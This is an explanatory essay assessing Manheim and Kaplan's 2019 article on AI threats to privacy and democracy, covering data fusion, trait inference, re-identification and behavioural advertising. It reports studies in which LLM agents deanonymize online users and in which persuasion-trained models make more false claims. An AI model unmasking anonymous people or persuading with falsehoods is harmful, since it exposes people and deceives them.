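# Karl Manheim and Lyric Kaplan on AI-driven data exploitation as a threat to privacy

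## What do Manheim and Kaplan argue, and why do they think AI needs so much personal data?

*Artificial Intelligence: Risks to Privacy and Democracy* (2019) is a law review article by Karl Manheim and Lyric Kaplan about how artificial intelligence can harm privacy and democracy, mostly in the United States. It grew out of an April 2018 lecture at Kansai University in Osaka. Manheim and Kaplan dated it October 2018, and the Yale Journal of Law & Technology published it the next year. Manheim joined the full-time faculty of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles in 1984 and has taught constitutional law, privacy and technology there. At the time of the paper, Kaplan was an associate in a law firm's privacy group. She later became AI counsel at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and then at Adobe, according to her Stanford Law School speaker biography, *Lyric Kaplan*.

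Manheim and Kaplan argue that AI threatens privacy because software that learns from data improves as the data grows, which gives companies building it a reason to collect more than they need today. Merging separate collections, which they call data fusion, links records about the same person into a profile, a set of recorded and guessed facts useful for predicting or influencing what that person does. Whoever holds the profile gains some power over the person. Manheim and Kaplan say American law does little to stop any of this.

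Everything else depends on the opening claim about data, and Manheim and Kaplan spend only a few paragraphs defending it.

### What they mean by privacy

Manheim and Kaplan start with the common law. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described a right "to be let alone", and in 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser sorted the court cases that followed into four harms: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising embarrassing private facts, putting someone in a false light, and appropriating a name or likeness. Most states let people sue over these. But when a company quietly merges a million shopping records, its conduct fits none of these harms well, so Manheim and Kaplan use four broader conceptions of privacy.

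Informational privacy is the right to control the flow of one's personal information, including what one shares in confidence. Decisional privacy, which Manheim and Kaplan also call autonomy, is the right to make one's own choices without intrusion. Behavioural privacy is the ability to act without unwanted observation, and physical privacy covers solitude, seclusion and protection from unlawful searches. The rest of the article relies almost entirely on informational and decisional privacy.

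Privacy matters to democracy because people need some room to form ideas, try them out and make mistakes while nobody is watching. Manheim and Kaplan connect informational privacy to political participation, freedom of conscience, economic freedom and freedom from discrimination. They also think a loss of informational privacy can lead to a loss of autonomy, because someone who holds a person's private information may be able to influence or control what that person does.

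### Why more data makes better predictions

The article's technical claim concerns supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, which is software that finds statistical patterns in data instead of following only hand-written rules. Suppose a phone company wants to predict which customers will cancel. It gathers past cases. Each case has some input facts, such as the age of the account and the number of complaints, and a label, which is the known answer: this customer left, that one stayed. The program contains adjustable numbers, or parameters, and training tunes them until the program's answers differ as little as possible from the labels. With *n* labelled cases, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

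(1/*n*) × the sum of loss(*f*θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) over all cases,

where *x*ᵢ holds the facts of a case, *y*ᵢ is its label, and the loss measures how wrong the prediction was.

The company wants the program to make few errors on customers it has never seen. A small sample contains many coincidences, and the program learns them along with the real pattern. For example, all three customers named Doris might have cancelled by chance. Adding more cases makes such coincidences less influential. Adding more variables helps the program tell apart customers who look identical on three facts but differ on a fourth.

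Manheim and Kaplan write that more variables make a model "more complex and potentially accurate". Greater accuracy isn't guaranteed, because each added variable is another chance to fit a coincidence, so adding variables without adding cases can make predictions worse.

From this they conclude that the companies with the best data will win, even if others have better algorithms. They also expect companies to collect more data than they need, because data with no current use may help train a later product, and to use data for purposes they didn't disclose when collecting it. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, a later essay in the same journal, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog likewise starts from the expectation that industry will take everything it can.

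The claim that "the best data wins" has partly held up, since more data does help, but each addition helps less. In the simplest statistical case, estimating an average, halving the error takes four times as many observations. Language models need a larger increase. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a curve in which the part of the error that more text can remove is inversely proportional to the amount of text raised to the power 0.28. Doubling the text cuts that part by about 18%, and halving that part takes roughly twelve times as much text.

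The same study is also good evidence for Manheim and Kaplan's argument. Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla on more than four times as much text as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, using about the same computing power. Chinchilla performed better despite being a quarter of the size, which showed that the field had been underestimating the importance of data.

Diminishing returns do not remove the motive to over-collect, either. A firm that sells billions of ads may find the last half a per cent of accuracy well worth having, and if each improvement requires twelve times as much data, it has a reason to collect that much.

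Data quality is a bigger problem for the idea that more is better. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small programming model on about 7 billion tokens (word fragments) of carefully filtered code and textbook-style text. It solved about half the problems in a standard test and beat models more than ten times its size. This contradicts Manheim and Kaplan's statement that more data always makes a better algorithm, but not their conclusion about the *best* data, since they also ask for accurately labelled data and speak of "quantity and quality".

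Part of that textbook text was synthetic, written by another AI model. Synthetic data can replace some human data, though the model that wrote it learned from human text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Nature* that when each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output, the models lose rare cases and then degrade. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the original human data in the mix avoids this. AI needs no human examples in some fields. In 2017, a year before Manheim and Kaplan wrote, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules.

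### How much of it has to be personal?

AlphaZero points to a bigger gap in the argument, which is that AI can need data without needing personal data. Manheim and Kaplan write in their introduction that AI needs data to work properly, and that this "means vast amounts of personal data", but their own primer on AI contains counterexamples. They describe Google's original search ranking, which counted the links between web pages and needed no facts about the person searching, and software that helps stockbrokers trade, which can run on prices. Another of their examples, software that helps radiologists read X-rays, does use data from patients.

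Whether an AI system needs personal data depends on its task. A program that predicts the shape of a protein needs data about proteins, while one that predicts what someone will buy needs data about people. It needs that data in training, to learn how buyers in general behave, and again in use, to learn about a particular buyer. Synthetic data and better algorithms can reduce the need in training, but they do very little to reduce it in use, because invented data can't show what a real person did. Manheim and Kaplan's claim that AI needs so much personal data is about right for advertising and social media, the businesses they mostly have in mind.

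Large language models fall somewhere in between. Developers train them on huge collections of web text that incidentally contain names, addresses and gossip, but what a model learns about grammar or chemistry doesn't depend on any one person's details. The claim that AI needs vast amounts of personal data is therefore too broad, though predicting individuals does require personal data, almost by definition. Manheim and Kaplan switch between these two claims. Kaplan kept the broad one when she adapted the article for *Deseret Magazine* in early 2025, writing of "the vast amounts of personal data required for AI to function".

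### Where the data comes from

Manheim and Kaplan write most about the Internet of Things, meaning sensors on bodies and in homes, cars, offices and public places that send data over a network with no person involved. They compare AI to a brain and these devices to the body that supplies it with sights and sounds. They cite the networking company Cisco's forecast of 50 billion new connected things by 2020 and one trillion by 2022.

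The market research firm IoT Analytics counted 11.7 billion connected things at the end of 2020 and about 14.4 billion in 2022, so the forecast was about four times too high for 2020 and seventy times too high for 2022. Adding phones and computers brings the 2020 count only to about 22 billion. The forecast should have looked odd even in 2018, since it implied twentyfold growth in two years and about 125 devices per person. But the argument doesn't depend much on the number of devices, since some, such as vibration sensors in factories, reveal nothing about anyone, and a single phone can reveal where its owner sleeps.

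Web tracking is better established. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer and can read back later. A pixel, or web beacon, is a piece of code or an invisible image that sends another company a record of the visit. Manheim and Kaplan write that together these tools can record how long someone stays on a page, how far they scroll, which site they came from, what device they use and who they are. Browsers let users send a "Do Not Track" request, but most sites ignore it because no rule requires them to honour it. Manheim and Kaplan declare that there is no privacy on the internet, but then take the more defensible position that encryption, ad-blockers and private networks sometimes protect it.

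Messaging services such as WhatsApp, WeChat and Skype are another channel for collecting data, along with email and phone calls. WhatsApp encrypts the contents of messages so that the company can't read them, but this doesn't protect the metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. Cameras on streets, drones and satellites and in licence plate readers also collect data. As an example of where this leads, Manheim and Kaplan cite the "smart city" that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs was planning, with sensors following everyone on foot or on wheels. Sidewalk Labs abandoned its Toronto project in 2020.

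Manheim and Kaplan use the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" for the business model that connects all this. It describes companies that make money by watching people and extracting their data instead of producing goods. In this view, users of a free service are closer to being the product than the customer.

Manheim and Kaplan add up the 2018 stock market values of Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google and offer the total, $3.5 trillion, as evidence of what personal data is worth. This is much weaker evidence than they suggest, because Apple made most of its money selling phones, Netflix sold subscriptions, and Amazon sold goods and computing. The case would have been stronger with only Facebook and Google, whose value did come from personal data.

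### The channel they missed

Manheim and Kaplan discuss chatbots as programs that pose as people, and cite a California law that makes bots identify themselves. They didn't foresee that hundreds of millions of people would type their questions, symptoms and worries into chatbots. Someone may tell a chatbot why their marriage is ending, whereas a cookie records only that they visited a page about divorce.

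Developers use these conversations to train their models. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six leading American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Some keep the chats indefinitely. Four of the six appear to include children's chats, and also customer data from the company's other products. These findings are uncertain because the policies often leave out essential details and describe only what a company may do. Still, they are close to what Manheim and Kaplan predicted, including the reuse of data from one product to build another.

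In April 2026, OpenAI began selling ads by the click inside ChatGPT. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, saw this as the business model that built Facebook arriving in a far more intimate setting. The data used to choose ads depends on the country and on whether the ads are personalised. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, explains the European privacy policy for the free plan and the cheap "Go" plan. Personalised ads may use past chats and require consent. Generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and device type, and OpenAI doesn't ask for consent to those. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes only ads based on the current conversation, like the generic ads in Europe. In Brazil, Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, reported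 that OpenAI uses chat history to personalise ads, shows them only to adults, and says it doesn't share personal data with advertisers.

The older channels feed into this one. Cox (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers can target ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or a phone's unique identifier. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, tested the system by buying ads. Bot Mutiny's summary of those tests, *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), adds OpenAI's reply that targeting a list requires at least 25,000 matched users, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within a day.

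OpenAI also uses a tracking pixel, which is a clear example of data fusion. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, found that ChatGPT creates an identifier linked to the user's account and stores it in a cookie. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT put the pixel, a piece of OpenAI's code, on their own sites. When the user visits one, the browser sends OpenAI the identifier and details of the page. Buchodi reproduced this on one phone and had seen 936 advertisers' pixels in several months of traffic. This one researcher's test shows that OpenAI can connect outside browsing to an account, but not what the company does with that connection.

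Advertisers see rather little. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, explains that OpenAI's system writes its own queries and matches ads to them. Advertisers can't see those queries, so the knowledge stays with the company that runs the chatbot. Not every company has taken this approach. In December 2026 Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, found that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot showed ads and that Meta used conversations with its chatbot to target ads on Facebook and Instagram, while Claude, Perplexity and Google's Gemini app showed none. A chatbot can evidently run on subscriptions or a parent company's money, at least for now.

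### What is a user worth?

Manheim and Kaplan say that people give up their information in exchange for free services, and they calculate that each North American user is worth over $1,000 to Facebook. In footnote 113, they start with Facebook's revenue of $13.54 per user per quarter, or $54.16 a year. They then "capitalise" this, which means finding the lump sum that would produce the same income for ever, by dividing the annual income by a rate of return. At 3%, $54.16 ÷ 0.03 gives $1,805.

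A 3% rate is very generous. It's roughly what a lender might charge a safe government, and a social network in 2018 was much riskier. At 10%, a more ordinary rate for a risky business, the same income is worth $542. Assuming growth could justify the lower rate, because the formula for a growing income divides by the rate minus the growth rate, and 10% less 7% is 3%. But the income would have to grow by 7% a year forever, and the footnote doesn't mention growth.

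The income figure also has problems. The footnote dates it to 2016, but Money reported the same $13.54 for the last quarter of 2015, in the United States and Canada only, up from $10.49 the quarter before. Facebook's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2015 says advertising is seasonally strong in the fourth quarter, so multiplying that quarter by four overstates the year. But revenue was rising fast, and AdExchanger's *Facebook Made Almost $20 In Average Revenue Per User In Q4* gives $19.81 for the same region a year later, so by 2018 Manheim and Kaplan's figure was too low.

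The larger mistake is to treat revenue as a measure of worth. Facebook had to pay for engineers, data centres and taxes out of that $54.16, and in 2015 its net income was 21% of its revenue.

| Starting figure | Per year | Value at 3% | Value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per user, US and Canada (footnote 113) | $54.16 | $1,805 | $542 |
| The same, keeping 21% as net income | $11.37 | $379 | $114 |
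| Revenue per user worldwide, 2015 | $11.96 | $399 | $120 |

The gap between revenue and profit was wider in later results. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, gives 3.64 billion daily users across its apps and net income of $9.86 billion. That works out at $17.75 of revenue and $2.71 of profit per daily user worldwide for the quarter, which included a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement.

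The same footnote cites *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018), which used auctions to estimate what Facebook is worth to its users. Participants named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid, so bidders had no reason to exaggerate. The average bid to deactivate for a year was $2,076 among students, $1,139 in a sample from a college town and $1,921 among online workers.

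A few very large bids pull those averages up. The median bids were only $200, $100 and $100, or $600, $200 and $200 including the people who refused to bid or asked for more than $50,000. None of the samples represents Facebook's users as a whole.

Manheim and Kaplan introduce this study with the word "similarly", but the two figures cover different periods. The $1,805 is a lump sum for all future years, while the $1,000 is the benefit from a single year. On an annual basis, Facebook took in about $54 from a user who got $100 or more of value by the median and over $1,000 by the mean. In money terms, the user gained more than Facebook did, which is hard to reconcile with a story about extraction.

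It doesn't refute that account, though. The bids measure what Facebook is worth to people whose friends are all still on it, not whether those people would prefer a network that collected less data. Bidders also can't lower their bids to account for data collection they don't know about. And a trade can benefit both sides and still be unfair when one side sets all the terms. Manheim and Kaplan's other complaint is that users who reject the terms have to go without the service.

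A cash alternative may be more realistic than the auctions suggest. In *On the Willingness to Pay for social media/messenger services*, WhatsApp users said they would pay an average of €1.66 a month for a social network and €2.43 for a messenger if they could pay with money instead of data. Meta's worldwide revenue in 2022 was about €3 per user per month across all its products, so a person who paid for two or three of them could replace the advertising revenue. However, participants were answering a survey question and did not have to pay the amounts they named.

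## What can AI work out about a person, and can it steer their choices?

Manheim and Kaplan think AI makes it easy for a company to learn about someone from the data it has collected, and that whoever holds this information can use it to influence that person. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

### From separate records to a profile

Suppose a supermarket has people's loyalty-card purchases, and a fitness app has records of how the same people sleep and exercise. Both companies also have their email addresses. A data broker, a company that trades in data about people who usually aren't its customers, buys both files and joins the rows that share an email address. This is called data fusion, and it produces one longer row for each person. If the files had no email addresses, the broker could match on birth date, postcode and sex instead, but would get some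 matches wrong.

Suppose 5,000 of these people once told the app whether they had a certain illness. The broker uses their answers to train a program to find the mix of purchases and sleep patterns that is more common among the ill. The broker then uses the program to guess which of the other 100,000, who never answered the question, have the illness.

Say it flags 90% of the people who have the illness, and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. The value of those flags depends on how common the illness is:

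| Share of people who are ill | Number ill | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,800 | 16% |

The program classifies 90% of people correctly in both rows. But when the illness is rare, most of the people it flags are healthy, because there are so many more healthy people for it to flag by mistake. A program that flagged nobody would be correct for 98% of people in the second row, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a program detects a rare trait.

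The 16% is about eight times the rate in the whole group, so an advertiser selling a remedy could still profit from a list that is wrong about five people in six. But an insurer who used the same list to raise premiums would overcharge thousands of healthy people.

### What the evidence shows about sensitive traits

In the privacy half of their article, Manheim and Kaplan assert that merged databases can reveal a person's health, religion and politics, but they cite no study that measures how well. They could have cited the founding study from 2013, in which Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel tried to predict the traits of over 58,000 Facebook users from their "likes". The researchers started with a table showing who had liked which of about 55,000 things. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* explains that they reduced this table to 100 numbers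 per person and used those to predict each trait.

*Toward Psychoinformatics* summarises the results as better than 80% for sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes. The 2013 study gives 88% for telling gay men from straight men and 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans. These figures measure how often the program was right when comparing one person from each group, such as one gay man and one straight man. That is easier than classifying a single stranger, and it doesn't show what share of the men flagged as gay would be gay in a population where most men are straight. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the program was mostly working from indirect signals.

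Researchers have also inferred other traits from other kinds of data. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates. The correlation between predicted and actual income was up to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes researchers inferring age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people.

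All of these programs had to be trained on data from thousands of people whose traits were already labelled. Large language models don't need this, because they have already learned the associations from web text. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as location, income and sex. Its first guess matched the human labels about 85% of the time.

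Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether a language model could guess Americans' politics from posts about other subjects. They used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users, with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats in each group. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones; random guessing would get 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit when it relied on the posts it labelled with the most confidence. Posts about religion were better clues to party than posts about music or sport, and words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" also helped.

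That is well above chance but far from certain. It probably overstates how well the model would do on the average voter, since Lee and colleagues picked Reddit users whose comments had been well received in a partisan forum, and such people are likely to be easier to classify. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so a current one might do better.

Stereotypes still mislead newer models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on texts chosen to break the usual link between formal writing and older writers. The models misjudged the writers' ages, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Someone who doesn't write like others their age may therefore get a confident but wrong entry in their profile.

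### Cambridge Analytica

The article's fullest example of profiling, from its half on democracy, is Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Cambridge academic Aleksandr Kogan ran a personality quiz on Facebook through an app that also collected data about users' friends. About 270,000 people installed the app, and it collected data on up to 87 million people. According to Manheim and Kaplan, the firm combined this with other data, up to 5,000 facts per person, and built personality profiles of 230 million Americans. It then aimed tens of thousands of ad variants at them each day.

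This is a good example of data fusion, since nearly all of those 87 million people had never seen the quiz, but a much weaker example of accurate inference. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports two meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) that found a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 between personality and predictions from social media. If a program with a correlation of 0.4 sorts people into a more outgoing half and a less outgoing half, it puts about 63% of them in the correct half, compared with 50% by chance.

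Manheim and Kaplan quote Cambridge Analytica's chief executive boasting that he had put Trump in the White House. In footnote 150, they cite an article in *The Atlantic* headlined with the claim that not even Cambridge Analytica believed its hype. They would have done better to raise that doubt in the main text. Because the firm obtained the data improperly, it harmed informational privacy whether or not the profiles worked.

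### Can AI infer everything from everything?

Jurewicz, Käfer and Kran (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* that AI can connect inputs from almost any domain to outputs in almost any other if it has examples to learn from. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call this idea "everything from everything" in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* and think it is close to a caricature.

They object to how researchers get their results, by what they call "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complicated idea to fit whatever data is easy to get. In one well-known study, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy, and trained a program on the colours in their Instagram photos. A clinician would use such a questionnaire alongside interviews, examinations and medical history. The program had only learned to predict the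 questionnaire result, but the researchers presented their findings as markers of depression.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum also point out that models of political leaning are usually trained on data from people who state their politics openly, and that companies then apply them to people who don't. The two groups may well differ, and testing the model on more people who state their politics won't reveal the difference. No one has a principled answer to how much accuracy is enough, either. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether a program that guesses party from faces with 72% accuracy should count as working.

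This is convincing for depression, where the questionnaire and the illness are different things. It is less convincing where a prediction can be checked against a plain fact, such as which party someone belongs to or whether they clicked. A program can predict those without any theory of politics or shopping. A company also may not care whether its inference makes sense. Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves mention that American insurers commonly use credit scores to set premiums, based on a correlation. An inference can cost someone money even if it is badly founded.

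Manheim and Kaplan say that "the age of privacy nihilism" has already arrived. They took the phrase from another headline in *The Atlantic* and never define it, but they seem to mean that companies can now learn so much that privacy is nearly gone. Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term more narrowly, to mean giving up on legal categories such as "sensitive data" because AI can supposedly infer sensitive data from ordinary data. Manheim and Kaplan don't propose that, and they want more regulation. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's criticism therefore applies to their exaggeration of what AI can do, but not to their call for regulation.

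The two sides also partly agree. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that protecting data based only on its type won't work, and want rules that also consider who is sharing it and why. Solove, in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, states the worry in more measured terms. He treats an inference as newly created data, which can expose things people neither expected nor wanted to reveal, and he thinks AI mostly makes old privacy problems worse.

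### Is anonymity an illusion?

Anonymity lets people act in public while hiding who they are. Anonymisation means removing identifying information from data so that nobody can trace it to a person. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes, which someone may later be able to match to the names. Manheim and Kaplan argue that AI is so good at re-identifying people that anonymity in public is now "an illusion at best". Only one of their four examples used machine learning.

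**Australian medical bills.** In 2016 Australia's health department published 30 years of billing records for 2.9 million people, with identities coded and dates shifted by up to two weeks. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, looked up public facts about well-known Australians, such as their children's birthdays, football injuries and operations reported in the news. They then ran 43 searches of the records and found seven unique matches, of which they thought three or four were probably right. Another promising match, based on a politician's tuberculosis test, turned out to be false when national statistics showed four such tests among similar people at about that time.

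These were ordinary database searches. They worked because a few everyday facts can be rare in combination. For example, more than 55,000 women in the data had a unique pattern of childbirth dates. Australia's privacy regulator nevertheless concluded that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable", which the same team disputes in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019).

Manheim and Kaplan report in a footnote that people can be re-identified with 95% accuracy from smart watches, smartphones and fitness trackers. The figure comes from *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which used data from motion sensors that volunteers in a government health survey wore on their hips between 2003 and 2006, not from any of those devices. The researchers trained a program on each person's data from Monday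 to Wednesday, then tested whether it could match their Thursday and Friday data to their record number.

In one group of 4,720 adults, the program matched 94.9%. But it also had six demographic facts about each person, including age, income and country of birth, and a simpler program using only those facts matched 81%. Movement data alone matched about 6%, which is still far better than chance, and adding only age and sex raised that to 32%. Machine learning contributed, but demographics accounted for most of the matches, and they would identify a smaller share of people in a group the size of a country.

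Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2015) studied three months of credit card payments by 1.1 million people. The place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the people. The researchers measured how many people had a unique pattern and didn't match anyone to a name. Critics replied that someone who is unique in a sample may have the same pattern as someone outside it. Culnane and colleagues answer that this doesn't matter if the searcher already knows the person is in the data, as the person's own bank would.

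In 2014 New York City released records of the previous year's taxi trips, with each cab's licence number turned into a code. There were so few possible licence numbers that the software engineer Vijay Pandurangan could run them all through the same formula and match each one to its code. Anthony Tockar, a data scientist, then read the licence numbers of cabs in paparazzi photos of celebrities and looked up their trips. He could identify the trips through failed pseudonymisation and some detective work, without AI.

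Manheim and Kaplan's evidence showed that anonymisation was often weak, but not that AI was the reason. Better evidence for the role of AI came from Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the details that directly identified them. An AI agent with web access correctly named 226 of them. About 90% of the names it gave were right, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that these people were much easier to find than most, since they had never tried to hide.

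The same team tested the agent on interviews in which scientists had talked to Anthropic about their use of AI. It appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists it looked for, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied an older problem, re-identifying people from a handful of film ratings published by Netflix. AI agents succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a traditional matching method.

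*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) shows that how easily AI can identify an anonymous person depends heavily on who that person is. Wen and Li had an AI write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had promoted themselves on Reddit, and the best models named 47% to 48% of the subjects. Across 1,250 genuine interviews, they could confirm only 43 matches, or 3.4%, though the true number could be higher because nobody outside Anthropic has the answer key. Masking names and places offered little protection. In a sample of the fictional interviews that models had already identified, at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of cases after masking.

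Lermen and colleagues observe that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would. The models need less effort to do it. Most people who post under a false name have been safe because nobody would spend hours unmasking them, and that protection is disappearing. "An illusion at best" is still too strong if applied to everyone, but it's a fair warning to someone who writes a lot online about an unusual job.

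### How behavioural advertising works

Information about people matters to decisional privacy only if someone can use it to influence their choices. The article's main example is behavioural advertising, in which advertising companies act as intermediaries between websites and advertisers. When someone opens a page, the site's software sends details about the visitor to an exchange, where advertisers' programs bid for the ad space before the page finishes loading. Each program estimates how likely the visitor is to buy. If a sale is worth $40 and the estimated chance is one in a thousand, showing the ad is worth 4 cents. If the visitor's profile raises the estimate to five in a thousand, showing the ad is worth 20 cents.

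Manheim and Kaplan concede that targeted advertising has benefits. People spend less time searching for things, sellers waste less money, and the revenue pays for services that would otherwise charge their users. But they worry that a detailed enough profile lets an advertiser create wants that people mistake for their own decisions. They describe a continuum from persuasion through manipulation to coercion, and say that people trying to influence others often come too close to coercion.

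Manheim and Kaplan don't say where the lines between persuasion, manipulation and coercion fall. Persuasion is usually understood as offering reasons that a person can weigh, and coercion as leaving the person no acceptable alternative. A shoe ad isn't coercive, however well targeted. Manipulation is a better term than coercion for what targeted ads might do. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides, such as showing casino ads to a person whose profile suggests a gambling problem. By this definition, most targeted ads aren't manipulative, but some clearly are.

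### Does it change what people do?

This part of the article cites no measured effect on anyone's behaviour. Field experiments by Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues (2022), covering more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, show that tracking helps advertisers win customers. When the system couldn't use data from other websites and apps to choose who saw an ad, the typical cost of gaining one additional customer rose by about 37%, from $44 to $60. This effect on purchases may come mostly from finding people who were open to buying, and it doesn't show that anyone's wants were false.

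Psychological targeting is closer to what Manheim and Kaplan fear. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed about 3.1 million women Facebook ads for a beauty retailer, one version written for extraverts and another for introverts. Women whose ad matched the personality suggested by their Facebook likes were about 50% more likely to buy than women whose ad didn't. But the campaign produced 390 purchases, roughly one for every 8,000 women. Dean Eckles and colleagues (2018) noted that Facebook's software, not chance, decided which women saw each ad, so the matched groups may already have been more likely to buy.

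AI can now write messages as well as choose who sees them. In her 2025 essay, Kaplan forecast that AI would generate new ads in real time for each individual, built around that person's "values, goals, fears, hopes and dreams". She expected these ads to be more likely to influence behaviour, but offered no measurements to support this.

Experiments so far have had mixed results, and they mostly test political arguments. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. The messages changed minds, but tailoring them to the reader made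 no statistically detectable difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found something similar in the largest test, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 different models. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion, which suggests that a chatbot can change someone's mind without a profile of them. Training a model to persuade made much more difference. The most persuasive models tended to fill their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

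These experiments gave the models only a handful of facts and a single conversation. A company that holds years of someone's private chats has much more information and might do better. Averages can also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people, like the gambler, who matter most to the argument about autonomy. But Manheim and Kaplan title their pages on behavioural advertising "Subverting Free Will", and none of these studies has measured an effect nearly that strong.

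## Why does the US Constitution offer so little protection?

The US Constitution does little about most of the profiles described so far, mainly because they belong to companies and the Constitution mostly restrains governments. Manheim and Kaplan add that the right to informational privacy is shaky, because judges inferred it from a text that never mentions it. They also say that the government can often get personal data from companies without a warrant, though that point is much weaker now than when they wrote.

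### A right the Supreme Court keeps assuming

In a footnote, Manheim and Kaplan write that the Supreme Court "assumed" a right to informational privacy in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977) and "questioned" it in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011). The Court actually assumed the right in both cases without deciding whether it exists.

*Whalen* concerned a New York law that required doctors to send the state a copy of every prescription for certain medicines with a high risk of abuse, such as opiates and amphetamines. The health department received about 100,000 forms a month and recorded each patient's name, address and age on computer tape. Patients and doctors sued, fearing that a leak would brand patients as addicts.

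All nine justices upheld the law. Justice John Paul Stevens distinguished between an interest in keeping personal matters private and an interest in making important decisions independently, which is close to Manheim and Kaplan's split between informational and decisional privacy. The state locked the tapes away, let few people see them and made it a crime to reveal a patient's identity, and Stevens concluded that the programme didn't threaten either interest seriously enough to violate the Constitution. He said only that a government's duty to prevent unwarranted disclosures "arguably" has constitutional roots in some circumstances.

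In *Nelson*, 28 workers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected to a background check that asked about recent drug treatment and asked their references whether they had any reason to doubt the worker's honesty. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six justices, assumed that a constitutional right to informational privacy existed but ruled that the questions were lawful, because they were reasonable for an employer to ask and a federal statute limited who could see the answers. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that no such right exists. Manheim and Kaplan's word "questioned" fairly describes how those two justices treated the right, but not how the Court did. Manheim and Kaplan also call the workers federal employees, though they worked for a contractor, the California Institute of Technology.

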